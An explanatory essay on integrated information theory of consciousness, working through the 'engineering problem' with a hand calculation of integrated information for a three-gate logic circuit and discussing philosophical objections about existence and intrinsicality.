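# Can a Conscious System Be Built under Integrated Information Theory? The Engineering Problem

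## What integrated information theory says exists

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, in 2004. According to IIT, a physical system is conscious when its parts affect one another as an irreducible whole, and each experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within such a system. The theory includes a mathematical measure that applies in principle to anything with interacting parts, whether neurons, transistors or a handful of logic gates. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) presents the current version.

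Tononi and his collaborators also conclude that only conscious things exist in the full sense, while tables, bodies and circuit boards exist for the conscious beings who observe them. In *Only consciousness truly exists?*, Ignacio Cea, Niccolo Negro and Camilo Signorelli (2024) used IIT's measure to compute that three logic gates, wired to one another and in the right state, form a conscious system. If the conclusion about existence also holds, an engineer with a breadboard could apparently make a thing that truly exists out of parts that did not. Cea and his colleagues named this the engineering problem. How serious it is depends on what IIT counts as one system and on what its proponents mean by "exist".

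### Starting from experience

Tononi starts with experience, whereas most scientific work on consciousness starts with the brain and tries to explain how experience arises from it. He starts there because experience is the one thing each person knows to exist without inference; even doubting it is an experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* traces this idea to Descartes. The existence of experience is IIT's "zeroth axiom". *Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) gives experience primacy both epistemologically, among the things people can be sure of, and ontologically, among the things that exist.

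Five more axioms describe what every experience is like. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) test each one by trying to conceive of an experience that lacks the property. Unity passes because, as Albantakis and colleagues argue, someone who tries to conceive of an experience without it ends up with two unitary experiences. Space, time, emotion and a sense of self fail the same test because people can conceive of experiences without them and sometimes have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or under drugs.

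Each of IIT's axioms has a corresponding "postulate", a requirement on a substrate, so that the axioms can be applied to a brain or a circuit. A substrate is a set of units that an experimenter can observe and manipulate. The postulates rely on IIT's definition of physical existence as *cause-effect power*: a thing exists physically if something can change its state and it can change the state of something in turn. This definition depends only on what happens to some units when an experimenter sets the state of others, with no separate role for mass, charge or laws of nature.

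| Property | In experience | In the substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is experience | Its units can take and make a difference |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | It takes and makes a difference within itself |
| Information | It is this specific experience | Its current state picks out one specific cause state and one specific effect state |
| Integration | It is a whole, irreducible to separate experiences | It picks out those states as a whole, irreducible to separate subsets |
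| Exclusion | It contains what it contains, neither less nor more | It is one definite set of units, neither less nor more |
| Composition | Distinctions and the relations among them give it structure | Subsets of its units have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from the middle column to the right-hand one as an inference to a good explanation, so it is weaker than a deduction. It assumes that a world exists outside experience and is best described starting from the smallest units that can take and make a difference. They hold that the requirements are jointly necessary and sufficient, so a substrate that meets them all is conscious, however simple its behaviour.

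A digital camera does not meet these requirements. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, each photodiode on the sensor registers light without affecting its neighbours. The picture informs whoever looks at it, but the sensor as a whole has no effect on itself.

### Units, states and the transition probability matrix

A *unit* is anything the analysis treats as a single component with a few possible conditions, usually on and off. The *state* of a system is the condition of each of its units at a given moment. Time advances in discrete steps.

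Suppose a system has two units, A and B, each of which is either on or off. At every step, each unit copies the other's previous state. If we write 1 for on and 0 for off, with A first, the system's four possible states are 00, 10, 01 and 11. An experimenter can put the system into each state and record how often each state follows. The resulting table is the *transition probability matrix*.

| State now | Next: 00 | Next: 10 | Next: 01 | Next: 11 |
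|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Everything else in the theory follows from this table and the current state. The experimenter has to force the system into every state, including states it would rarely reach by itself, because IIT is based on what the system could do rather than what it usually does. When the candidate system is part of something larger, the units outside it are background conditions. The calculation fixes them in their current state when assessing effects, and weights their possible earlier states by how well each would explain the current one when assessing causes.

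### Intrinsic information

The postulate of information requires a system to pick out a specific effect and a specific cause. The 2023 formula for the effect side is

$$ii_e(s,\bar s)=p_e(\bar s\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(\bar s\mid s)}{p_e(\bar s)}$$

In this formula, *s* is the current state and *s̄* is a possible next state. *p*ₑ(*s̄* | *s*) is the probability that *s̄* follows when an experimenter puts the system into *s*. *p*ₑ(*s̄*) is the chance level, the average probability of *s̄* over all possible starting states, weighted equally. The logarithm gives the *informativeness*, which is how far the current state raises the probability of *s̄* above chance. The factor in front of it is the *selectivity*, which falls when probability is spread over several next states.

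On the cause side, *s̄* stands for a possible previous state:

$$ii_c(s,\bar s)=p_c(\bar s\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_c(s\mid \bar s)}{p_c(s)}$$

The logarithm now compares the probability that *s̄* leads to the present state with the chance level of the present state. Selectivity is the probability that *s̄* came before, given the present state, calculated using Bayes' rule on the assumption that all earlier states were equally likely a priori. The system's effect state, *s*′ₑ, and cause state, *s*′꜀, are the candidates with the highest scores. The unit of measurement is the *ibit*, or intrinsic bit, a quantity in bits multiplied by a probability.

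When the copying pair is in state 10, state 01 follows with certainty. The chance level of 01 is one in four, so the effect information is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 ibits. Only 01 could have led to 10, so the cause information is also 2 ibits. If each unit copies correctly only nine times in ten, the probability of 01 drops to 0.81 and the effect information drops to 0.81 × log₂(0.81 / 0.25), about 1.37 ibits. The lower probability reduces the result twice because it appears both inside the logarithm and as the factor multiplying it.

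Redundancy also lowers a system's score. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) start with four deterministic units that do four different jobs, which gives 4 ibits each of cause and effect information. When they give one unit the same job as another, two earlier states can lead to the present one. Cause information falls to 1.5 ibits and effect information to 3. A system therefore scores well when each state comes from only one state and leads to only one state.

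*Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) revises the measure by defining intrinsic information as the smaller of two quantities, differentiation and specification, but the numbers in the engineering problem come from the 2023 formulas.

### Cutting the system at its weakest link

Two unconnected systems on the same table could have plenty of intrinsic information between them without being one thing. The postulate of integration calls for a test of unity, and the test is to cut the system and see what it loses. A *partition*, written θ, divides the units into at least two parts and severs connections between them. Severing is notional: the calculation replaces the signal on a cut connection with random noise, as if the sending unit were equally likely to be in any condition. The loss on each side is

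$$\varphi_e(\theta)=p_e(s'_e\mid s)\left|\log_2\frac{p_e(s'_e\mid s)}{p_e^{\theta}(s'_e\mid s)}\right|_+$$

$$\varphi_c(\theta)=p_c(s'_c\mid s)\left|\log_2\frac{p_c(s\mid s'_c)}{p_c^{\theta}(s\mid s'_c)}\right|_+$$

These have the same form as before, with one substitution. The superscript θ marks a probability in the cut system, and that probability takes the place of the chance level. The bars with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, so a cut that makes the selected state more likely counts as no loss. The integrated information for a given cut is whichever side loses less:

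$$\varphi_s(\theta)=\min\{\varphi_c(\theta),\,\varphi_e(\theta)\}$$

A cut may remove a part's inputs, its outputs, or both. Suppose B still copies A, but A no longer responds to B. Cutting the connection from B to A changes nothing, so the loss is zero and the two units do not form one system, even though A affects B. To belong to a system, a part must both affect the rest and be affected by it.

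Many cuts are possible, and φs is the loss at the weakest one. Finding it takes a correction for size, because a cut through many connections will tend to destroy more than a cut through few. In a system of four units, separating one pair from the other in both directions severs up to eight connections, while cutting the inputs of a single unit severs three. An uncorrected search would tend to shave off single units even where the real seam ran down the middle. Marshall and colleagues prove that the largest loss any cut could cause equals the number of possible connections it severs, and the search divides by that number:

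$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{\varphi_s(\theta)}{\sum_i |S^{(i)}|\,|X^{(i)}|}$$

|*S*⁽ⁱ⁾| is the number of units in part *i*, and |*X*⁽ⁱ⁾| is the number of units whose connections into that part the cut removes. The division, or *normalisation*, serves only to locate the weakest cut, θ′. The value of φs is the undivided loss there.

For the copying pair in state 10, a cut in one direction makes one unit's next state random. The probability of 01 falls from 1 to one half, a loss of 1 ibit over one connection. A cut in both directions lowers it to one quarter, a loss of 2 ibits over two connections. The figures are the same on the cause side. Both cuts therefore have a normalised loss of 1 ibit per connection. Ties go to the cut with the larger loss before normalisation, so φs is 2 ibits.

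Realistic wiring produces less integrated information (φs). Marshall and colleagues compare two systems of four noisy units. The first has symmetrical connections throughout, and its φs is 0.34, or 48% of its intrinsic information. The second consists of two tightly connected pairs with weak links between them. Its weakest cut runs between the pairs, and its φs is 0.15, or 21% of its intrinsic information.

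### Finding complexes, one after another

The same units usually belong to many candidate systems. A pair may have positive φs, and so may a trio that contains it or one of its members alone. Under the postulate of exclusion, only the candidate with the highest φs can be conscious, and it is called a *complex*. Albantakis and colleagues work through a noisy system of three units, aBC, where lower case means off and upper case means on. The unit a alone has a φs of 0.04, the pair aB has 0.17, and the whole trio has 0.13, so the pair is the complex. Adding C brings in another unit but also makes the system easier to divide.

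The search then continues. Once the best-scoring set is known, the algorithm removes its units from the pool and looks for the best set among those left over, until no units remain. Marshall and colleagues run it on a miniature universe of eight units:

- One unit, F, has a strong connection to itself and comes first, with φs = 0.49.
- Five units, A to E, whose strongest connections form a closed loop, come second with 0.12.
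- G and H have strong mutual connections but behave very noisily, and they come last with 0.06.

The five-unit group shows what determines a system's borders. Intrinsic information rises with each unit added from A onwards, but φs stays low until the fifth unit closes the loop, because until then a cut can pass through the gap without crossing a strong connection. Adding F, G or H to the five creates a new place to cut without crossing a strong connection, which lowers φs again. If two overlapping sets tie for the maximum φs, neither is definite and both are excluded.

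In principle, the search also covers different scales. According to *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), the units of a complex are typically "macro-units", each made of many smaller units, at whatever scale gives the complex the highest φs.

Composition is assessed only after a complex has been found. Each subset of the complex's units that has an irreducible cause and effect within the complex contributes a *distinction*, and wherever causes or effects overlap there is a *relation*. Together, the distinctions and relations make up the cause-effect structure, which IIT equates with the experience. Each distinction and relation has its own value of integrated information, and the sum of those values is Φ ("big phi").

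φs determines which set of units is conscious, and Φ gives the quantity of its consciousness. A high φs does not guarantee a high Φ, because Φ depends heavily on the number of units. A complex of *n* units can have at most 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions. Unit F in the miniature universe has four times the φs of the five-unit loop, but it can have only one distinction, while the loop could have 31. Tononi and Boly put the upper limit of Φ at 14 ibits for a complex of two units and about 5,000 for four. According to IIT, a tiny circuit can therefore be conscious but have almost no experience.

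### What it takes to exist

Each minimum and maximum in the calculation is based on a claim about existence. The most basic is the *principle of being*: to be is to have cause-effect power. Albantakis and colleagues compare it with a passage in Plato's *Sophist*, where the power either to act or to be acted on is enough for real existence, whereas IIT requires both.

According to the *principle of minimal existence*, nothing exists more than the least it exists. A system with a strong effect on itself but a weak cause within itself exists as one thing only to the weaker degree, so φs takes the smaller of the cause and effect values. The principle also explains why φs is measured at the system's weakest cut, since a system cannot be more unified than it is there.

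According to the *principle of maximal existence*, what exists among competing candidates is the one that exists the most. IIT uses this principle to identify a system's cause state and effect state, and to determine which of several overlapping sets of units is a complex. Albantakis and colleagues reason that if having the highest φs is the reason to accept that one set of units exists as a single entity, it is equally the reason to deny that the sets overlapping it do. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) derives a further rule, "no free existence", under which each unit can support the cause-effect power of only one conscious entity, because otherwise the same power would be counted twice.

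A complex with its cause-effect structure is an *intrinsic entity*. It exists for itself, since there is something it is like to be it, and Tononi and colleagues call this absolute existence. Other things with cause-effect power exist only for an observer. Those that are well integrated, unlike a random sample of air molecules, are *extrinsic entities*. The standard example is a human body, which probably has a higher φs than the same body without some of its organs, or than a pair of ears plus a pair of shoes. But if IIT is right, a set of units somewhere in the cortex has a much higher φs than the whole body. That set is the person's complex, and the body, which overlaps it, is only a relative maximum of φs. The rest of the body condenses into minute entities, called "ontological dust".

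Tononi and colleagues use the term *great divide of being* for the line between what exists for itself and what exists only for something else. Tables, rocks, planets and societies probably exist only for something else, as do most of the objects that the sciences study.

This divide is hard to read figuratively in Tononi's texts. Albantakis and colleagues write that overlapping sets with a lower φs are "excluded from existence". According to *Only what exists can cause*, the neurons of a conscious person's complex "cannot *also* exist", either as neurons or as small entities in their own right. Bodies and rocks exist only from the perspective of some conscious entity, "and so they do not properly exist". An earlier version of that sentence, which Cea, Negro and Signorelli quote, had "truly" instead of "properly". Tononi and Boly write that if anything is an illusion, it is the existence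 of neurons as such. They apply the same standard to people. As far as someone in dreamless sleep is concerned, they have ceased to exist, even though a friend at the bedside finds a body of the usual weight and temperature.

Critics of integrated information theory call its underlying claim about existence the *principle of true existence*. The principle is that "only phenomenal existence is true existence", where phenomenal existence means being conscious. Cea and Signorelli (2025), in *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, trace it to a remark by Tononi's group that consciousness is "the only existence worth having—what we might call true existence".

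Under this principle, a small difference in φs can decide whether something truly exists. In one example from Cea, Negro and Signorelli, two pairs of units, AB and AC, share unit A. AB has a φs of 0.32 ibits and AC has 0.28, so AB is a conscious being, while AC exists only for whoever examines it.

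## A circuit of three logic gates that the theory counts as conscious

A logic gate is an electronic component whose output is on or off depending on its inputs. The example in *Only consciousness truly exists?* uses three gates, each of which takes its two inputs from the other two. Gate A is an OR gate, which turns on when at least one input is on. Gate B is an AND gate, which turns on only when both inputs are on. Gate C is an XOR ("exclusive or") gate, which turns on when exactly one input is on. Cea, Negro and Signorelli report that when the circuit starts with A on and B and C off, the three gates together form a complex with a φs of 0.42.

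The critics took the circuit from IIT's own literature. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) introduced IIT 3.0, the previous version of the theory, and its main worked example was the same three gates in the same state.

Cea and his colleagues calculated the 0.42 with PyPhi, an open-source Python package that Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) describe as a reference implementation of IIT's mathematics. The circuit is small enough to check by hand, and doing so shows what the number depends on.

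### Eight states and where they lead

The starting state is 100, where the digits show whether the OR, AND and XOR gates, in that order, are on (1) or off (0). Together, the three gates have eight possible states.

| State now | OR next | AND next | XOR next | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| **100** | 0 | 0 | 1 | **001** |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
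| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 111 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |

In state 100, the OR gate's inputs are both off, so it turns off. The AND gate has one input on and one off, so it stays off. The XOR gate has exactly one input on, so it turns on. The circuit is now in 001, and the next update returns it to 100. Left alone, it alternates between these two states indefinitely, so 100 never lasts longer than one update.

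No state leads to 010 or 011, because the AND gate turns on only if the XOR gate was on, and in that case the OR gate turns on too. In *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, Danilczuk, Pokropski and Suffczynski (2026) simulated three model neurons that behaved like these gates and found the same two unreachable states. These states still matter to the calculation, because IIT calculates its chance levels by averaging over all eight starting states.

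### What the present state picks out

On the effect side, state 100 leads to 001 with certainty, and it is the only one of the eight states that does. The chance level of 001 is therefore 1/8, and the effect information is log₂(1 / 0.125) = 3 ibits.

The past is less definite because both 110 and 001 lead to 100. Each has a probability of 1/2 of being the previous state, which is the selectivity on the cause side. The chance level of 100 is 2/8, so the cause information is 1/2 × log₂(1 / 0.25) = 1 ibit.

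Under the 2023 rules, the system's cause state is whichever possible cause gives the higher integrated information, but here the two give the same amount.

### The weakest cut

The next step is to replace connections with noise and measure how much the circuit loses. An AND gate is off for three of the four possible combinations of inputs, so if pure noise replaces both inputs, the gate will still be off at the next update with probability 3/4. The loss on the effect side is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 ibits.

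The AND gate is also off now, so noise on its inputs would have produced its present state with the same probability of 3/4. But the selectivity of 1/2 halves the loss on the cause side, to about 0.21. Since φs is the smaller of the two values, the loss from this cut, which severs two connections, is 0.21 ibits.

The OR gate gives the same total in a different way. It is on now, and an OR gate is on for three of its four input combinations, so the loss on the cause side is again 0.21. The loss on the effect side is much larger, because the gate will turn off next, and with noisy inputs it would do so only a quarter of the time. With noisy inputs, the XOR gate is equally likely to be on or off, so the loss is 1 ibit on the effect side and 0.5 on the cause side.

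| Inputs replaced by noise | Connections cut | Effect loss | Cause loss | Smaller loss | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 2 | 2.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.104 |
| AND | 2 | 0.415 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.104 |
| XOR | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| OR and AND | 4 | 2.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.104 |
| All three | 6 | 3.415 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.153 |

Many other cuts are possible, such as severing a gate's outputs, but each costs at least 0.14 ibits per connection. Three cuts therefore tie for weakest: the OR gate's inputs, the AND gate's inputs, and both together. Under the tie rule of Albantakis and colleagues, the one with the largest undivided loss counts, which is the cut through both gates' inputs:

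$$\varphi_s=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{\tfrac34\times\tfrac34}=\log_2\tfrac43\approx 0.415$$

This rounds to the 0.42 that Cea and his colleagues report. The opposite tie rule would have halved it to 0.21. Both values are above zero, so the circuit is irreducible under either rule.

### Why no smaller set wins

A positive φs is not enough. The three gates form a complex only if no single gate or pair among them scores higher.

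A single gate scores zero. Its next state depends on the other two gates, not on its own present state, so knowing its present state raises no probability above chance. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The same holds for an unconnected gate. In IIT 3.0, single elements were excluded as complexes by definition because they cannot be divided. Cea and his colleagues write that the separate components would "presumably" score zero, and the calculation confirms this for a gate treated as one indivisible unit. They object that the circuit would be a mind made from parts that do not exist, and this objection depends on the parts scoring zero.

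For a pair of gates, the third gate is a background condition. Its current state is known but its earlier state is not, because the two possible past states, 110 and 001, differ at every gate. Whichever gate is left out was therefore equally likely to have been on or off.

- **OR with XOR.** The AND gate's earlier state is a coin toss, and flipping one input of an XOR gate always flips its output. The XOR gate was therefore equally likely to end up off whatever the OR gate had been doing. Cutting the connection from OR to XOR costs nothing on the cause side, so φs is zero.
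- **AND with XOR.** This pair fails in the same way. The OR gate's earlier state is now the coin toss, and it hides any influence of the AND gate on the XOR gate.
- **OR with AND.** Here the problem is on the effect side. The XOR gate is off, so the AND gate will be off at the next update whatever the OR gate does. Cutting the connection from OR to AND costs nothing.

No smaller set of gates in the circuit therefore competes with the trio's 0.42. This result depends on how the calculation treats the gate left out of each pair. In their 2022 version of the measure, Marshall and colleagues fixed outside units at their current state for causes as well as effects. With the AND gate fixed at off, the OR and XOR gates copy each other and score 2 ibits. With the OR gate fixed at on, the AND and XOR gates also form a perfect loop and score 2 ibits. Both pairs would outscore the trio, but because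 they tie and share the XOR gate, each would exclude the other. The trio would then be selected as the next best candidate.

### One update later

The result for 100 does not hold for the circuit's other states. The next state is 001, which only 100 leads to, so the AND gate was off in the previous state and is still off. With the AND gate off, the OR and XOR gates copy each other. That pair has a φs of 2 ibits, while all three gates together have 0.83, so the pair is the complex and the AND gate is not part of it.

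Applying the 2023 rules to each state that the circuit can reach gives the following complexes.

| State | Complex | φs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | OR, AND and XOR | 0.42 |
| 001 | OR and XOR | 2 |
| 000 | OR and XOR | 2 |
| 110 | AND and XOR | 2 |
| 111 | AND and XOR | 2 |
| 101 | None | 0 |

The trio itself scores zero in state 101. The two states that could have led to 101, 010 and 011, differ only in the XOR gate, so cutting that gate's outputs does not change the cause.

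So 100 is the only state in which all three gates form one conscious system. A running circuit would be a three-gate complex at one update, a two-gate complex at the next, and then a three-gate complex again. The engineering problem still arises, because it requires only that a conscious system exist at one moment. But it is misleading to say without qualification that these three gates, wired together, are conscious.

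Danilczuk and colleagues list the IIT 3.0 Φ of the three gates in every state. Φ is positive in all six reachable states, from 0.25 in 001 and 110 to 1.92 in 100. In 101, Φ is 1.82, but the 2023 φs is zero. Φ and φs measure different things, so the difference between a Φ of 1.92 and a φs of 0.42 does not show a fall in consciousness. The 2025 revision of intrinsic information requires another calculation.

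### Building it on a breadboard

Cea and his colleagues briefly describe how to build a physical version. The three gates go on a breadboard, a plastic board whose sockets hold components without solder, and jumper wires connect them. A 5-volt supply powers the circuit, and pull-up and pull-down resistors set its starting state. A pull-up resistor connects a wire weakly to the supply, which keeps the wire on when nothing else is driving it, while a pull-down resistor keeps a wire off by connecting it weakly to ground.

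A circuit built exactly this way would not follow the transition table. In the table, all the gates change at the same moment, but real gates respond within nanoseconds of a change in their inputs, and never at exactly the same time. In state 100, both the OR gate and the XOR gate are due to change. If the OR gate is faster, every gate is off, and the circuit stays in 000. If the XOR gate is faster, the circuit goes to 101, then 111, then 110 and back to 100, where the same two gates are again due to change. The circuit doesn't go from 100 to 001 in either case. Since IIT derives everything from the transition table, a circuit with other transitions needs its own calculation, and the 0.42 does not apply to it.

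The resistors are also too weak for their task. In a closed loop like this one, a gate already drives each wire, and its output overrides the resistor.

The standard remedy for both faults is to add a flip-flop, a memory cell that stores one bit, to the output of each gate and connect all three flip-flops to one clock. At each tick, every flip-flop takes on its gate's latest output and holds it until the next tick, so the three units, each now a gate with its flip-flop, change together. Flip-flops commonly have inputs for forcing them on or off, so the engineer can start the circuit in any of its eight states and measure its transition table.

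The clock does not become part of the conscious system. A part of a complex must both affect the other parts and be affected by them. The clock affects the memory cells, but nothing in the circuit affects the clock. When Danilczuk and colleagues counted a one-way source of random signals as a fourth element in their simulation, the Φ of the four elements was zero at every setting.

The memory cells are harder to dismiss. IIT uses the time step that gives the highest φs, so the engineer cannot choose it, any more than the set of units. Between the ticks of a slow clock, each cell only preserves its own state, which over a shorter step amounts to a connection from the cell to itself. A single unit with a strong enough connection to itself can form a complex, as unit F did in Marshall and colleagues' miniature universe. The individual cells might then have a higher φs than the trio. Whether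 a physical build is a three-gate complex therefore depends on its components as well as its wiring diagram.

Cea and his colleagues claim only that such models can in principle be built as real circuits, which is reasonable because a clocked version follows the table at each tick. Albantakis and colleagues present the small networks in their paper as illustrations of the calculation, not as causal models of actual substrates. They add that any practical causal model will be incomplete and leave out the smallest units. The score of 0.42 therefore applies to an idealised circuit, and a physical circuit has that score only if nothing inside its parts, or at a different time step, scores higher.

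The engineer has to build the circuit physically, because simulating it is not enough. Danilczuk and colleagues caution that a positive Φ in their simulated network does not necessarily make the network conscious. They cite Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who hold that consciousness belongs to physical systems and cannot exist in a simulated environment. The computer that runs PyPhi has its own wiring, and calculating the circuit's φs on it does not create the circuit.

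### What so small an experience would be like

If a physical circuit did meet the conditions, it would be conscious according to IIT, and the theory's proponents accept this. Albantakis (2025) argues in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that any theory with definite conditions for consciousness implies some simplest system that meets them. Adding a minimum size or a requirement of living tissue could avoid this result, but Albantakis considers such an addition unscientific if it explains nothing further and serves only to exclude an uncomfortable case.

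The argument also applies to IIT's rivals. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a widespread network broadcasts it to many specialised processes in the brain. Albantakis cites earlier work suggesting that two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace would meet the theory's functional criteria. Proponents of global workspace theory generally resist calling such a network conscious, but have not specified what it lacks.

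This defends IIT against the charge that its consequences are uniquely strange, but it is not evidence that the circuit is conscious. Albantakis concedes that nobody can check a toy model for experience the way scientists check other predictions, and that theories of consciousness can be tested only on people who can report what they experience. The claim that the circuit is conscious is extrapolated from whatever success IIT has with human brains. Some critics doubt the theory because they think this extrapolation leads towards panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present in everything. IIT does not go that far. For instance, these same three gates form no complex when they are in state 101.

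The closest published example of what the experience would be like is the "minimally conscious" photodiode in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. It has two elements, a detector that responds to light and a predictor that remembers the detector's last state and feeds it back. An observer would say the device detects light, but nothing in its experience could mean "light", because each element's causes and effects within the system concern only the other element. A temperature sensor with the same internal wiring would have the same experience. The 2014 paper describes the experience roughly as "it is like this rather than not like this", with no further detail.

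The three gates would have a little more than that. In IIT 3.0, the forerunners of distinctions were called "concepts", and the 2014 analysis found six of them in the circuit: one for each gate, one for the OR–AND pair, one for the AND–XOR pair and one for all three gates together. The current version allows at most seven distinctions among three units. It also requires each distinction to agree with the cause and effect states of the whole system, so some of the six may not qualify.

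The circuit would not experience logic, electricity or the number 100, which are the engineer's terms for describing it. IIT also does not attribute thoughts to the circuit, or any perception of its surroundings. Albantakis describes how the theory explains the feeling of space by the structure that grids of units specify, and the feeling of time passing by arrays of directed grids. Three gates in a loop have no such grid, so on this account the circuit would feel neither space nor the passing of time. Its behaviour would not reveal the experience either. The 2014 paper shows that a network without feedback can reproduce the responses of an integrated one over a limited number of steps and, according to IIT, have no experience.

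## The objection that a mind would be made from parts that do not exist

Tononi has acknowledged that wiring components together can change what exists. In a 2017 book chapter, he wrote that connecting elements in certain ways is "far from ontologically innocent", because it "truly brings new things into being, including conscious beings". Cea, Negro and Signorelli quote this remark in *Only consciousness truly exists?* and ask what the engineer had to work with beforehand. Their argument runs as follows:

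1. Only complexes truly exist.
2. Before assembly, at least some of the gates, wires and other components are not complexes.
3. An engineer can assemble these components into a complex.
4. An engineer can therefore make something that truly exists, at least partly, out of things that do not.

Premise 1 is the principle of true existence, taken literally. Premise 3 follows from Albantakis and colleagues' claim that the postulates apply in principle to any system of units in a given state. The critics use the three-gate circuit, which has a φs of 0.42, as their example.

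Premise 2 is a claim about hardware. A breadboard is a passive platform, and nothing about its structure suggests that it has any integrated information. The critics concede that a power adapter is more complicated inside and might contain a complex. This concession barely weakens their argument, because they assume that a real thing can have only real ingredients, and a single unreal ingredient would violate that rule. To reject the premise, a defender of IIT would have to show that every gate, wire and resistor contains a complex.

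The argument is strongest when the non-existent part is a gate, because the conscious system consists of the three gates' effects on one another. An unconnected gate does score zero if it counts as one indivisible unit. The breadboard and the power supply keep the circuit running, but they are not among its units, so a defender could treat them as external support.

The conclusion is strange, but it contradicts IIT only with the added premise that what truly exists cannot come from or depend on what does not truly exist. The critics support this premise mainly by appeal to intuition. It resembles the old principle that nothing comes from nothing, and most people would accept it without argument, but someone who already denies that tables truly exist may not.

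IIT does allow the loose gates a lesser kind of existence. *We need to explain subjective experience* (Signorelli, Cea and Prentner, 2026) lists three ways a physical thing can exist under the theory: it can be a conscious entity, be a constituent of one, or be observed or manipulated by one. A loose gate on the workbench meets only the last condition, so it exists only in relation to the engineer. The 2024 paper concludes that the engineer could create an independent consciousness "just by properly arranging ideas in our minds".

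That is an overstatement. Imagining three gates in a loop does not build a circuit, and a broken wire will stop a real one whatever the engineer believes. But this correction does not help IIT much, because if loose gates behave as they do regardless of what anyone thinks, there seems to be more to them than their place in the engineer's experience.

The problem does not depend on the engineer either. Suppose an unconscious robot takes the gates from a sealed box and wires them together with nobody watching. The gates meet none of the three conditions until the robot finishes, yet the result is a conscious being. The first conscious being raises the same difficulty, since nobody was there to observe what it formed from.

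### How a change elsewhere can end a conscious being

The 2024 paper pairs the engineering problem with a second one, which the critics call the intrinsicality problem 2.0. Their example is the two pairs of units, AB and AC, that share unit A. Connections of strength 0.6 run both ways between A and B and between A and C. A and B are on, and B has a connection of strength 0.2 to itself. C is off and scores zero by itself. The critics then switch C on and give it a connection of strength 0.4 to itself, leaving A and B as they were.

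| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unit C | Off, no connection to itself | On, connected to itself |
| φs of AB | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| φs of AC | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Complex | AB | AC |

AB is no longer a conscious being, although its units have the same states and the same connections to each other as before. The critics suggest that something similar could happen in a brain if a neighbouring neuron started firing and became more excitable through learning.

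AB's own score also fell, and without that fall it would still have been higher than AC's 0.30. C sends signals to A, so it is one of AB's background conditions. When C is on, A's present state depends more on C and less on B, which weakens the link between A and B. AC therefore overtakes AB partly because AC's score rose and partly because AB's φs depends on the state of elements outside AB.

The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch had already described both kinds of dependence in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (2019), which calls a property intrinsic if having it does not consist even partly in how other things are. A person's height is intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room is not, because a taller person can walk in. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic, like height. Removing the oxygen from a room makes people lose consciousness, but only by changing their brains. Under IIT's exclusion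 postulate, however, being conscious is a matter of scoring higher than every overlapping system, which makes it extrinsic, like being the tallest.

Mørch gives the example of split-brain patients, in whom damage to the bridge between the hemispheres may leave two separate streams of consciousness. Repairing the bridge could make an area spanning both hemispheres the maximum of integrated information again, which would end both streams even if the repair changed nothing inside either hemisphere.

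In a more extreme case, someone connects brains in a grid and keeps adding more. The grid's integrated information grows with its size. When the grid's integrated information exceeds that of a single brain, every brain in the grid stops being conscious at once, including those far from the latest addition. Tononi pointed out to Mørch that noise in the connections would eventually stop the growth, so a real grid of brains might never reach that point. Mørch replies that a grid of simpler conscious elements could still reach it. Tononi also confirmed that a change in background conditions can by itself alter a system's integrated information.

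IIT's proponents can answer that "intrinsic" in IIT means "for itself", and that a system can exist for itself and still depend on its surroundings. Mørch reads the axiom the same way, and *Only consciousness truly exists?* accepts that this reply removes the contradiction.

The surprising consequence remains, but other theories have trouble avoiding it too. Mørch argues that nearly every theory of consciousness must give up one of three claims: that consciousness is intrinsic, that conscious systems do not overlap, or that consciousness is made up of more basic properties. For example, a global workspace minus one neuron is probably still a global workspace. Either the brain contains many overlapping minds, or only the largest workspace is conscious, and being the largest is not an intrinsic property.

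Mørch thinks IIT should give up the claim that more basic properties make up consciousness. Mørch instead prefers the view that tiny conscious entities fuse into a single new consciousness when they form a maximum of integrated information. The new consciousness replaces them and is intrinsic, even though the conditions that produced it were not.

Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, argues that this does not solve the problem. He imagines two gates that belong to a larger complex, and an exact duplicate of the pair built outside any complex. Simple devices send the duplicate the same signals, at the same moments, that the original pair receives from its neighbours. If the duplicate has some integrated information and no overlapping system has more, it is conscious. The original pair is not, because the larger complex excludes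 it. The pairs therefore differ in consciousness even though they are physically identical and behave identically, whether consciousness consists in integrated information or is caused by it.

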